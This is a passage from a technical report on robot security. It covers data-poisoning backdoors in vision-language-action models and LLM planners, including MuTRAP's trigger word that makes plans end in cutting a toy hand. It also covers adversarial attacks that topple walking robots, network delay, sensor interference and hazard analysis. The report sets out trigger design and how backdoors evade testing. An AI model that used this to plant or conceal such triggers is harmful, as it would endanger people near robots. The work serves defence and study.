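Most of these attacks only make the robot fail. Making it carry out a task the attacker chose is much harder, because the robot has to approach, grasp, lift and place an object correctly. Li and colleagues attempted this with a trigger that combined an object and a phrase. With 4 percent of the training data poisoned, the robot completed the attacker's task in an average of 58.4 percent of simulated trials and 50 percent of trials on a real Franka arm. For one model, the rate fell to 19.2 percent on the longest simulated tasks.

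In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, published in November 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues reduced the share of poisoned data to 1 percent. They report that four models completed the attacker's task in 78.2 percent of simulated trials on average. They also trained one model on 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks, and ran it on a real arm. The planted behaviour was to ignore instructions and put an extra blue cup on a plate whenever that cup was on the table. With the cup present, the robot did this in 46 of 80 trials (57.5 percent) and failed at its assigned task in 72 (90 percent). Without the cup, it succeeded at its assigned task in 60 percent of trials, compared with 62.5 percent for an unpoisoned model.

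This attack is harder than the figure of 1 percent suggests, because the attacker also has to control the training, whereas Bühler and Schutera's attacker only contributes data. Huang and colleagues first optimised the appearance of the trigger object, then trained separate sets of weights on the clean and poisoned examples so that the many clean examples would not overwrite what the model had learned from the few poisoned ones. With the same 1 percent of the data poisoned, models attacked with earlier methods, which mixed the two kinds of data in the usual way, completed the attacker's task at most 15.5 percent of the time on average.

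The study is therefore evidence about a dishonest model supplier or a company that offers training as a service. It provides less evidence about a dishonest contributor, although one comparison gives some cause for concern. On one model and group of tasks, the optimised object raised the attack success rate to 68.8 percent even without the separate sets of weights. A contributor with a copy of the base model might be able to design such an object in advance.

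### MuTRAP: a poisoned planner, a toy knife and a toy hand

The best-known demonstration targets a planner instead of a VLA model. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) studied robots that send requests to a large language model on a shared server and receive a list of steps. A developer can adapt such a model to kitchen work without changing it by training a "soft prompt", a short series of numbers that the software places before every request. The researchers poisoned only the soft prompt, so inspecting the model on the server would not have revealed the backdoor.

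They tested seven language models, each with two trigger words. When a request included a trigger, the plans contained between 97.3 and 100 percent of the malicious steps, such as finding a knife, grabbing it and cutting a hand. This measure gives partial credit, so a plan that only fetched the knife would still raise the score. Without a trigger, the plans contained almost no harmful steps.

When the researchers executed normal plans in a simulated household, the average success rate was slightly higher after poisoning for all five models they compared, but success on individual tasks changed a great deal. One model's success rate fell from 96.9 to 61.5 percent for working on a computer and rose from 4.7 to 50.8 percent for turning on the television. A developer who checked only the average would have missed these changes.

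For the physical demonstration, the researchers mounted an arm on a wheeled Segway base beside a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. They asked the robot to serve an apple, using the trigger word in the request. The robot produced a plan that began with the apple and ended with cutting the toy hand, then carried it out. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows one malicious and one harmless run on the real robot. The high percentages come from written plans, and the physical run shows only that a robot can execute such a plan.

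The paper was accepted for IROS 2026, a robotics conference, where it attracted press attention. The paper's robot was not a humanoid, and the success rate of nearly 100 percent covers seven language models. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) nevertheless presents the paper as a warning about humanoids and reports that rate "across various robot models".

A poisoned planner is easier to guard against than a poisoned VLA model because its output is readable text. A plan checker such as RoboGuard could reject a step like "cut hand" before the arm moves, as Al Nahian and colleagues suggest. A VLA model outputs numbers for the joints, and no single set of numbers looks malicious.

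### Why ordinary tests miss the result

An attacker might steal a LeRobot contributor's password and add three poisoned episodes to a dataset. Or an attacker might replace a model file that a company downloads, and nobody notices because the file is unsigned. Both are ordinary security failures, and a security reviewer may rate them as minor because the dataset is public and contains no secrets. The safety team may then test the trained robot, find that it works, and approve it.

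Neither team knows the chance of harm once an attack has occurred, as in the invented calculation at the start. Bühler and Schutera's experiment measures something close to it. With three poisoned episodes in the training data, the robot failed in all 90 trials with the trigger, while tests without the trigger showed no sign of the backdoor. Running 3,000 clean trials instead of 30 would measure the normal failure rate more precisely but still not reveal the backdoor.

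This chain is partly inferred, because the researchers poisoned their own copies of data and models. None of them describes stealing an account or getting a poisoned episode into someone else's product.

There are too many possible triggers for testers to try them all. MuTRAP's triggers were two tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion such pairs, and trying them all at one per second would take about 79 years. If the trigger is an object or a starting position, testers have no finite list to search.

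Trying a few hundred random words is still worthwhile because it can expose careless attackers. When Al Nahian and colleagues planted ten hand-chosen triggers, unrelated words set off the malicious behaviour up to 71.6 percent of the time. With optimised triggers, this fell to 2.5 percent. The test is harder to interpret for a VLA model, since an odd word nearly halved smolVLA's success even without poisoning.

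Backdoors can also reduce normal performance. In a physical test by Fu and colleagues, an unpoisoned model put strawberries into a bowl in 26 of 30 trials, while the poisoned model succeeded in only 17 without any trigger. A developer with a trustworthy version for comparison would have had good reason to investigate. Someone who had downloaded only the poisoned model might have attributed the failures to the difficulty of the task.

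### Signatures, provenance records and audits

A developer can sign a dataset or model file so that users can detect any later change. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* recommends keeping an unbroken cryptographic record from training to deployment and checking the weights against known fingerprints before every update. It advises against relying on firmware signing alone, citing the weakness in Unitree's update system. The EU's product rules also cover secure updates.

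These measures would stop an attacker who swaps the model file after the developer has signed it. They would not help if the developer trained on poisoned data, because the poisoned model would have a valid signature and fingerprint. Likewise, an attacker who controls a contributor's account may be able to sign episodes in the contributor's name.

Provenance records help with that case because they can show who recorded each episode, when, on which robot, and what anybody changed afterwards. If a contributor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can remove the affected episodes and retrain. Retraining should start from a version of the model from before the poisoning, because further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. When Huang and colleagues gave their poisoned model 5,000 more steps of clean training, its attack success rate fell only from 86.4 to 73.4 percent, and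 its clean success rate fell from 95.2 to 90.2 percent.

A developer can also audit the episodes before training. The poisoned episodes that Bühler and Schutera made should be easy to find, because the camera image never changes and the arm's target never moves. Those in *State Backdoor* reverse the correct movements, so a program that compares the recorded movements with the video might detect them. SilentDrift's should be harder to find, because its designers made the altered movements look like good demonstrations. None of the three studies tested such audits, so these are predictions.

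An auditor may also find planted behaviour that is not malicious. Guo and colleagues propose using their method as a watermark. The owner of a dataset plants a harmless response to a secret starting position, and can later use it to show that somebody trained a model on the data without permission. In their tests, they identified the correct position on the first guess 97.3 percent of the time. If such watermarks become common, owners will need to declare them, or auditors could mistake a real backdoor for one.

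### Detecting a trigger while the robot is running

TrustVLA looks for signs that a trigger has just affected the model. Fu and colleagues found that in two different attacks, INFUSE and BadVLA, the model's internal uncertainty became unusually uniform across the image when the trigger appeared. Their defence works in three steps:

1. It calculates an anomaly score from the model's internal state and compares it with a threshold set during a small number of clean runs.
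2. If the score is too high, it covers small regions of the image one at a time to find one whose removal brings the score back to normal.
3. It paints over that region to match the surroundings and lets the model continue. If no region explains the score, it switches to a fail-safe mode.

In simulation, the TrustVLA defence detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for the BadVLA attack and all 2,000 for the INFUSE attack, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs of each. Without the defence, the trigger reduced the robot's success rate to zero. With it, the robot lost an average of 7.0 percent of its normal success rate under BadVLA and 2.2 percent under INFUSE. Compressing the images or adding noise to them had no effect on either attack.

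The results on a real arm were more modest. With the trigger present, the poisoned model succeeded in only 1 of 30 trials on each of the two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 for the strawberry task and 24 for stacking blocks, compared with 17 and 28 for the same model without a trigger. It recovered most of the performance lost to the trigger, but could not restore the strawberry performance lost to the poisoning itself.

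Zero false alarms in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15 percent. A robot doing 200 tasks a day could still have a false alarm every three or four days.

The greatest limitation is that TrustVLA looks for a compact, visible trigger. The table applies its stated scope to the attacks described above.

| Attack | Trigger | Data poisoned | Where tested | Could TrustVLA's method apply? |
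|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | Word in the instruction | 0.9% | Real arm | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Arm's starting position | 10% | Real arm and simulation | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Brief visual mark | Under 2% | Simulation | In principle; untested |
| Li and colleagues | Object and phrase together | 4% | Real arm and simulation | Perhaps, by hiding the object; untested |
| Huang and colleagues | Extra object | 1% | Real arm and simulation | Perhaps; untested |
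| Al Nahian and colleagues | Word in the request | 10% for each trigger | Written plans, simulation and one robot | No |

TrustVLA does not cover the two attacks with the strongest results on real arms, or *TrapVLA* (2026), in which inconspicuous wording activates a failure that the attacker has configured in detail. TrustVLA also needs access to the model's internal state, so a customer whose robot relies on a model in the manufacturer's cloud could not run it.

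Checking the model's output would work the same way whatever the trigger. VicOne recommends recording how a robot's model normally behaves and raising an alarm if, for example, the distance the robot keeps from obstacles suddenly changes by half a metre. This could reveal a robot that freezes or swings towards a person, but it would probably miss a drift of a few centimetres.

### From robot arms to mobile and humanoid robots

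Nearly all of this evidence comes from real or simulated robot arms working at a table. MuTRAP's robot had wheels, but the demonstration took place within the arm's reach, and none of these studies tested a humanoid. The results would apply to mobile and humanoid robots only if several conditions held.

**The robot would have to learn from data that outsiders can influence.** This is plausible for a humanoid's arms, since developers can fine-tune VLA models for them in much the same way. It is less likely for walking, because developers usually train walking policies by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. An attacker would have to tamper with the simulation, the reward or the finished weights.

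**An attacker may need more than a few poisoned episodes in larger and more varied datasets.** Bühler and Schutera's experiment used three poisoned episodes alongside 320 recordings of a single task at a single table. A home robot may learn hundreds of tasks in many rooms, and no published result shows whether the number of poisoned episodes would have to grow with the number of tasks and rooms.

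**The model would have to recognise the trigger while the robot moves.** Visible triggers were less reliable on real arms than in simulation, and a walking robot's camera also shakes and sees objects from changing distances. A fixed starting position makes sense as a trigger for a factory arm, but less so for a robot that begins each task wherever the last one ended. Trigger words would work best on mobile robots, because they do not depend on where the robot is standing.

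**A robot's low-level controller may change or block a planted movement.** In the arm experiments, the model's output largely determines where the joints go. A humanoid may have a separate balance controller that changes or rejects unusual commands, and a mobile robot may have obstacle avoidance that stops it before a collision. Such a controller could weaken an attack, but it could also make a simple one worse, since the locked position that only disabled the SO-101 arm might make a humanoid fall over.

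MuTRAP meets these conditions most easily because its trigger is a word and its planner outputs steps such as "find" and "grab", which can run on any robot with those skills. MuTRAP's most dangerous step, however, requires a robot that can already cut.

Moving to mobile robots would also affect the TrustVLA defence, whose threshold comes from clean runs in the place where the robot will work. Fu and colleagues make no claims about its performance after a severe change of surroundings. An arm may face the same table for years, but a delivery robot can pass through a bright lobby, a dark corridor and a crowded lift in five minutes. If unfamiliar rooms raise the anomaly score, the operator will have to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more triggers.

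## Walking robots: corrupted sensing, late messages and the problem of stopping

A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride because of a poisoned model falls over, whereas a robot arm would stay where it is. Legged robots have to balance during every task, so false or late information can be dangerous even when nobody has changed the task. Switching off the motors, the easiest remedy for other robots, does not leave them standing still.

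### How a walking policy keeps its balance

A walking policy is trained by trial and error in a simulator. It receives a reward for following commands such as "forward at 0.4 metres per second", and the rewards stop once the robot falls. Developers use a technique called domain randomisation, varying the friction, load and sensor noise between runs so that real conditions will resemble some of those in training.

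The simplest policy that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested reads 48 numbers at each step. Three give the commanded velocity, three the direction of gravity relative to the body, and six the body's own movement. The other 36 are the angle, speed and previous target of each of the robot's 12 joints. From these, the policy calculates a new target angle q* for every joint, and a simple controller converts each target into a torque:

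τ = k_p(q* − q) − k_d·v

Here q is the joint's current angle and v is its speed. The constant k_p sets how hard the joint pulls towards the target, and k_d sets how strongly it resists fast movement. Many policies repeat this cycle 50 times a second.

A standing robot behaves roughly like a pendulum balanced upside down. Without correction, a small lean grows in proportion to e^(t√(g/h)), where t is time, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the centre of mass. At a height of 0.7 metres, the lean doubles about every 0.19 seconds. If the motion sensor reports a lean that does not exist, the policy's correction makes the robot lean.

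Late readings can make a fast tremble in the robot's legs grow, because they delay the force meant to slow it. A correction that arrives d seconds late lags behind a vibration of f cycles per second by 360 × f × d degrees. Once the lag passes 90 degrees, the correction starts to strengthen the vibration. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, this happens above 6.25 cycles per second.

### Searching for the disturbance that causes a fall

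Random tests reveal little about the worst case. To search for it, Shi and colleagues trained a second neural network that was rewarded for making the robot fall. In simulation, this network toppled a robot running a basic walking policy in every trial, with pushes of at most 100 newtons in each direction. Four standard push tests in the same range caused no falls in 1,000 trials. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, only three succeeded.

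They then tested a much stronger policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. This policy had worked in a competition in underground tunnels and caves and rarely failed in the field. The adversary could gradually change the walking commands by up to 0.5 metres per second and the measured orientation by up to 3 degrees. These changes destabilised the robot in simulation and in reality, where the researchers stopped the trial just before it fell. When they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright in both settings.

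On a flat indoor floor, ANYmal's ordinary orientation error peaked at almost 3 degrees. The adversary therefore needed only errors of ordinary size, arranged in an unusually harmful order. Such an order rarely arises by chance, but an attacker who controls the readings can choose it.

Within these limits, the adversary could not topple the robot by changing only the commands, changing only the measured orientation, or applying only small forces to the feet, but any two of these together were enough. The robot would therefore have passed both a security review that tried only forged commands and a safety test that tried only sensor errors.

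Shi and colleagues then retrained the policy in simulation, with a 5 percent chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. A newly trained adversary could not topple the robot even with orientation errors of 5 degrees, and the robot followed commands about as accurately as before. This result is encouraging, but it shows only that one new adversary failed to find a weakness. In a simpler experiment, they retrained a policy against pushes from one side, and the next adversary toppled the robot by pushing from the other.

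In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to the Unitree G1. They penalized the adversary for each intervention, so it learned to wait for moments when the robot was vulnerable. In one simulated run, the adversary left the robot alone on flat ground, then made it fall as it started to climb stairs. The table gives success rates in simulation under random and targeted disturbances, with the same size limits for both.

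| Disturbances during training | Success under random disturbances | Success under targeted disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random | 94.4% | 0% |
| Targeted | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The adversary could read the simulator's exact record of the robot's state and alter sensor readings, joint commands and motor strength. Most intruders would have less power than this, so the zeros reflect a worst case rather than a likely attack.

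The retraining also helped when nobody was interfering with the robot. The researchers tested each policy on a real G1, with 20 attempts each on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. The policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of its 100 attempts, and the one trained with targeted disturbances succeeded in 90. On stairs, the success rate rose from 45 to 85 percent. A manufacturer can therefore justify this kind of training on safety grounds alone, without estimating the chance of an attack.

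A real intruder may be more likely to write a program than to train an adversary. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write programs to attack and defend a simulated G1 over eight rounds. They assumed the attacker already had access to the robot's middleware. The robot had to walk 3 metres on flat ground, which it did in all 16 runs without an attack. Of 40 attacks on the undefended robot, 30 disrupted the walk. Some fed it false tilt readings until it fell, and others led it off course.

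The defences recovered only part of the loss. Against the 30 effective attacks, the defended robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 runs. In one successful case, the defending agent simply lowered its filter's upper limit for tilt readings from 0.35 to 0.22 radians (about 20 to 13 degrees). The robot then completed two of three walks under an attack that had previously made it fall.

The other ten attacks had not stopped the undefended robot. Yet the published totals imply that the robot reached its goal in only 14 of 30 runs when it faced these attacks with a defence running. The researchers ran each attack only once without a defence, so some may have failed by luck. But a filter can also do harm if it discards readings that the policy needs, so developers should judge it by whether the robot stays upright as well as by how many false messages it blocks.

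### What an intruder on the network could add

An intruder can delay messages without forging any, for example by flooding the network with traffic. How much this matters depends on which messages are delayed.

Joint commands are the most sensitive to delay. In *SONIC-K1*, Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026) trained a policy that makes the Booster K1, a small humanoid, imitate recorded human movements. In simulation, the robot stayed up in at least 98 percent of tests with a 2-kilogram load, with motors at 70 percent strength, or with three times the usual sensor noise. When joint commands arrived 20 milliseconds late, it succeeded 98.5 percent of the time, but at 40 milliseconds its success rate fell to 56.0 percent.

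The team then retrained the policy with random delays of up to 40 milliseconds and the real robot's torque limits. In a separate test of both versions under the same conditions, the success rate with a 40-millisecond delay rose from 76.7 to 96.6 percent. Retraining took about nine hours on one graphics processor and made the movements slightly less accurate. The researchers made four changes at once, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from training with delays. The real K1, wearing a safety belt, shook its legs during steps and turns with the first version but not with the retrained one.

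The delays in the K1 tests represented slow hardware, not an attack. An intruder who added the same delay at the same point would presumably cause the same falls.

Ordinary tests can favour the policy that copes worse with delay. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two policies for a four-legged robot. One managed harder terrain in simulation, but with a bouncy gait that had all four feet off the ground 22 to 26 percent of the time. When the researchers added a 20-millisecond delay, which neither policy had encountered in training, the bouncy policy's speed error nearly tripled, while the steadier policy's rose by about a third. In a simulated run on rough ground, the bouncy robot tipped over after about five seconds, while the steadier one kept trotting.

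A safety team that tested without added delay might have chosen the bouncy policy because it climbs better. A security team might have rated a flaw that adds 20 milliseconds of delay as a nuisance. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they would leave a robot that could fall because of a minor network flaw.

Memory may help a policy through a short interruption. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) reports that a policy with memory kept a steady stepping rhythm when joint readings were an extra 320 milliseconds late, while the leg movements of a policy without memory shrank. However, the researchers fed both policies observations without letting their outputs move a robot, so the test could not show whether a robot would fall, which can happen even when it keeps stepping in rhythm.

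How dangerous a delay is on a remote-operation link depends on where the balancing is done. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) considers a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds acceptable between a handheld controller and a robot that balances by itself. Much less delay is tolerable if a distant computer controls the joints. In their survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) conclude that a humanoid can rely on a nearby server for planning, learning and model updates, but has to estimate its state and keep its balance on board, because a delayed control update can make it fall. For messages that affect balance, they consider the longest delays more important than the average amount of data the link can carry. A developer who moves walking control to a server to save weight or battery power makes network faults, whether accidental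 or deliberate, more dangerous.

Sabouri also warns that a 50-millisecond delay can make a four-legged robot miss a step on stairs and tumble. This figure is inferred, since the survey cites no experiment for it. The warning is plausible if the delay affects the signals that time the steps. A late command from the operator would not have that effect on a robot that times its own steps, but it could still be harmful in other ways, for instance if the command is "stop". By Sabouri's grading, only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources provide direct evidence from four-legged robots.

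The evidence on flooding is also indirect. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, a review by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, lists flooding among the known attacks on middleware. The underlying measurements cover lost messages and the robot's speed, not its balance. Flooding could plausibly cause the delays that toppled the simulated robots, but only if the balance signals travel over the flooded network.

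In a replay attack, an intruder records genuine messages and sends them again later. Encryption and signatures alone do not prevent this, because the messages are unaltered. The robot must also check a counter or timestamp to confirm that each message is new. Replayed tilt readings would describe a posture the robot had already left, so they should affect balance much as a long delay does, although this too is an inference. In the simulated G1 study, an early defence checked the order of messages but could still mistake an old state for a newer one. The defending agent added further checks, but the robot did not reach its goal in any of the next round's 15 attacked runs.

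### Interference with the sensors

An attacker near the robot may be able to disturb its sensors without using the network. In *Phantom Menace*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm with four VLA models. They aimed light, sound or electromagnetic interference at the arm's cameras and microphone while it picked up and placed blocks. Without interference, the arm succeeded in 33 of 40 trials. Across six kinds of camera interference, it succeeded in 12 of 240. It dropped objects, grasped the wrong ones, hit its surroundings or moved erratically.

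The researchers say their physical results closely matched their simulations, but the two clearly differed for one type of interference. With unwanted images projected into the camera's view at the highest intensity, one model still completed 81 to 98 percent of its simulated tasks but succeeded only once in ten trials on the real arm. The simulated and physical tasks were not identical, but a developer who relied on the simulation would have dismissed a serious problem.

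Lu and colleagues also retrained the models on disturbed images and tested them again in simulation. The most vulnerable model's success rate with blurred images rose from 0 to 66.6 percent on one group of tasks, but its success rate with wrongly joined images remained at zero on the longest tasks. Retraining slightly reduced success on undisturbed images.

Unlike the bolted-down arm, a humanoid can fall. Camera interference might send its hand to the wrong place or hide the edge of a stair, but the motion sensor matters more for balance. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which electromagnetic interference corrupted the data passing between a motion sensor and a flight controller, and the system failed. The same interference could make a walking robot fall, though this is an inference from that experiment.

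Such a fall is plausible, because orientation errors of 3 degrees contributed to ANYmal's loss of balance in the tests. But the adversary timed those errors precisely, whereas crude interference would probably produce wild readings that a filter could easily reject. The robot would then have to avoid falling without a reliable measure of its tilt.

### Why switching off does not make a biped safe

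Cutting the power is the standard response to a serious fault in most machines. It is also a natural response to an intrusion, because an intruder cannot control a machine that has no power. Sabouri notes that a wheeled robot can stop where it is, whereas a four-legged robot has to keep balancing while it recovers. A biped has an even smaller base to balance on. When its motors lose power, its joints go limp and it collapses.

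Such a fall can injure someone. If the centre of mass of a 41-kilogram humanoid drops by 0.6 metres, the fall releases 41 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 241 joules. That is more than three times the energy of the 15-kilogram robot dog running at 3 metres per second in the earlier example. Only part of this energy would reach a person underneath, but the robot has hard edges and could land on their head.

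Emergency stops therefore create a conflict between safety and security. Safety engineers want anyone nearby to be able to stop a robot immediately and without a password. On the Vision 60 patrol robot, anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could trigger the emergency stop. If a biped had the same flaw and its emergency stop cut the power, an intruder could make it fall when someone was close. A physical button on the robot is safer than a wireless command that needs no password, because the person pressing the button can at least see who is nearby.

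Responding to an intrusion is equally difficult. An IT team would normally disconnect or shut down a compromised computer. On the G1, the Locomotion PC runs the motors, so shutting it down while the robot is walking would probably make the robot fall. Keeping it on might leave the intruder in control. The operator could first tell the robot to sit, but the compromised computer would have to carry out that command.

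A gentler option is damping, in which the motors resist movement without holding the joints in position, so the robot sinks instead of dropping. The software for the K1 includes a damping key that works at any time. It also has automatic guards against excessive tilt, falls, fast joint movement and outdated sensor data. These are sensible protections against faults, but they are part of an application, so an intruder with root access to the computer running it could presumably disable them. Damping doesn't help a person already under the robot.

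*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes FIRM, a learned policy for coping with falls, and compares it with an earlier method for standing up afterward. In simulation, a robot carrying an extra 10 kilograms stood up in 75.6 percent of attempts with FIRM, about as often as with the earlier method. With an extra 20 kilograms, FIRM succeeded in 21.2 percent of attempts, compared with 5 percent for the earlier method. Getting up again helps the robot's owner but not anyone the robot has already hit. A learned response also needs trustworthy sensor readings, which the robot may no longer have after an attack.

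The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has begun drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, including bipeds. The project was at an early stage in 2025, and draft requirements can change before publication, so an assessor should check the standard's current status before relying on it. In the meantime, an assessor can ask the manufacturer what position the robot ends in after an emergency stop, how long it takes to get there, and which sensors and computers must be working for it to do so.

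### A safety controller with its own sensors

A manufacturer could add a small, separate controller that takes over when the main computer fails or is attacked. It would run a fixed program that lowers the robot into a crouch, and would accept no network messages. It would also need its own motion and joint sensors, because a monitor that relies on data from a compromised system can be deceived. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a real robot arm.

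The safety controller must be able to cut off the main computer's commands at the motor drives. Otherwise, the two might send conflicting commands to the joints. In Benaharon and colleagues' simulation, competing motor commands made the G1 fall.

The controller also has to act quickly. In the pendulum example above, a lean grows by about 45 percent in 100 milliseconds. Waiting for certainty could leave too little time to recover, but reacting to every odd reading would interrupt the robot too often for it to be useful. A controller that checks the robot 50 times a second makes 1.44 million checks in an eight-hour day. Even one false alarm per million checks would make the robot crouch once or twice a day, possibly on a staircase or in the path of a forklift.

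Duplicate sensors are not fully independent if the same interference can affect both. A second motion sensor of the same model, mounted beside the first, might fail in the same way at the same time. A different type of sensor, with separate wiring and shielding, would reduce this risk but add cost and weight.

The crouch itself is the hardest part. Engineers can check a short, fixed program much more thoroughly than a learned policy, but it may not be able to safely lower a robot that is in mid-stride, on stairs or carrying a heavy box. A learned program might handle more of these situations, but then the safety controller would be as hard to verify as the policy it is meant to replace. Developers could instead make the robot take shorter steps, move more slowly and avoid bouncy gaits, so that the fixed program can always lower it safely.

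None of the experiments above included an independent safety controller, so its benefit is inferred. Researchers could test it by repeating the simulated attacks on the G1 with such a controller installed and counting how often the robot ends in a crouch instead of a fall. They should also run the controller for long periods without any attack to find out how often it interrupts normal work.

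## One hazard analysis for faults, learning failures and attacks: a hospital delivery robot

A joint assessment is easier to try on a four-wheeled robot than on a humanoid, because a four-wheeled robot can usually stop without falling over. The example here is an invented robot that carries meals, linen and medicines around a hospital. A learned policy steers it through the corridors using camera images, a fleet server sends it destinations, and the manufacturer updates its software remotely. A hospital buying one could ask for three separate assessments, covering the machine, its network and its use of AI.

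### What the usual assessments leave to each other

Engineers assess machines under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. They define how people will use the machine, identify hazards, estimate the risk from each and reduce it, first through design, then with guards and protective devices, and then with warnings. According to *Safety of machinery*, a page on the standard's revision from the German standards body DIN, the next edition will add subclauses on cybersecurity and protection against corruption. The current edition, from 2010, lacks them, so an engineer can follow it properly without asking what an intruder might do. The revision has been slow, and BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) identifies the text published on 20 July 2026 as the third draft. The public had until 14 September to comment on it.

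Security specialists can follow IEC 62443-3-2, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020). They draw a boundary around the system, divide it into zones with common security requirements, and identify the conduits, or groups of communication channels, that connect the zones. For each zone and conduit, they list threats and vulnerabilities, determine the consequences of an attack, estimate its likelihood without protection, and set a target security level. Determining the consequences requires someone who knows what the robot will do once an attack succeeds. A safety engineer can often work this out from the design of a programmed machine, but someone has to test a learned policy with false or late inputs.

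ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives guidance on AI in safety functions. A safety function, such as braking for a person, achieves or maintains a safe state when a particular hazard arises. TR 5469 grades each use of AI by its influence on the safety function. At level A1, the AI can make decisions within that function. At level D, a barrier such as a software sandbox prevents the AI from affecting the function. TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. Class III had no known adequate methods when the report appeared. Deep learning models probably belong to Class II or III.

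If the delivery robot's policy alone decides when to brake for a person, it is at level A1. If a separate device can stop the robot whatever the policy commands, the policy may qualify for level D. At level D, existing safety standards are sufficient for any class of AI, and the model may continue learning in use. Separation therefore saves the manufacturer a great deal of work, but it depends on security, because an intruder who breaks out of the sandbox invalidates the level D rating even without changing the model's weights.

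TR 5469 does not cover how to control malicious action. It refers readers to IT security standards for attacks such as buffer overflows. For inputs crafted to mislead a model, it recommends evaluating their effect on safety before deciding how much protection to add. It accepts that developers may sometimes leave protection out if the only possible attackers are also the only possible victims. That exception might apply to a hobbyist alone with a robot arm, but not to a hospital delivery robot that shares corridors with patients and visitors.

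The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is due to succeed TR 5469. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as a set of requirements, and BSI says the series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The series was still unfinished in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose voting closed on 11 April.

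### STPA and its security extension

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to avoid, rather than from the parts that might break. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from an accident model that Leveson had proposed in the early 2000s. In her model, safety depends on how people, software and machinery control one another, so a system can be unsafe even when every part works as designed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

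1. The analysts list the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system they can influence.
2. They draw a control diagram. Each controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, sends control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback. It chooses its actions using a process model, its picture of the current situation.
3. They identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands that create a hazard by being given, withheld, mistimed or held too long.
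4. They look for the circumstances that could cause each unsafe control action, then write safety requirements to prevent them.

The process model is the hardest part to apply to a learned policy because the policy's representation of the corridor is spread across its weights and internal calculations. An analyst can ask a nurse what she believed about the corridor, or read a variable in an ordinary program, but has to infer the policy's representation from tests.

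William Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec to bring information security into the same analysis. Analysts keep the losses, the control diagram and the unsafe control actions. At the fourth step, they also ask how somebody could cause each unsafe action on purpose. They start from a movement that must not happen and work back to anyone who could cause it, so they don't need a list of known flaws to begin.

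Others have since adapted the method. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an enhanced version of STPA-Sec for the battery systems of hybrid cars. It also cites a study that estimated risks to connected vehicles by combining a related method, STPA-SafeSec, with a standard list of threat types and a probability model.

### Losses, hazards and controllers for the delivery robot

The hospital and the manufacturer might agree on four losses. ISO 12100 covers only injury to people, but STPA can include any loss that matters to those affected.

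- **L1:** The robot injures a patient, visitor or member of staff.
- **L2:** A patient comes to harm because medicine arrives late or at the wrong ward.
- **L3:** Outsiders obtain private information about patients.
- **L4:** The robot damages equipment or the building.

They would then list the hazards that could lead to these losses.

- **H1:** The robot is moving while a person is within its stopping distance (L1).
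- **H2:** The robot is blocking a fire exit, a lift or an emergency team (L1, L2).
- **H3:** The robot's compartment is open to someone who should not have the contents (L2, L3).
- **H4:** Camera images or delivery records are open to outsiders (L3).
- **H5:** The robot is moving too close to a wall, door or piece of equipment to stop in time (L4).

The control diagram for the robot would show the following connections.

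| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's developers | Navigation policy | Release new weights | Driving logs, incident reports |
| Hospital staff | Fleet server | Request deliveries, set timetables | Delivery status |
| Fleet server | Robot's route | Send destinations, maps and timetables | Position, battery level |
| Navigation policy | Drive controller | Set speed and direction, brake | Camera images, wheel speeds |
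| Drive controller | Motors and brakes | Set torque and braking force | Wheel speeds |
| Person nearby | Motors and brakes | Press the stop button | Sight and sound of the robot |

Each set of weights the developers release may change when the robot brakes, even though they never send a braking command. The fleet server only sets where and when the robot drives, but this also determines what inputs the policy receives. A list of parts would include both the server and the policy but would not show either of these effects.

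Such a diagram may miss connections if it is based on incomplete information. The Unitree G1, for example, contacted two outside servers without notifying its user, so an analyst working only from the manual might have left them out. Someone should compare the diagram with the connections a real robot makes.

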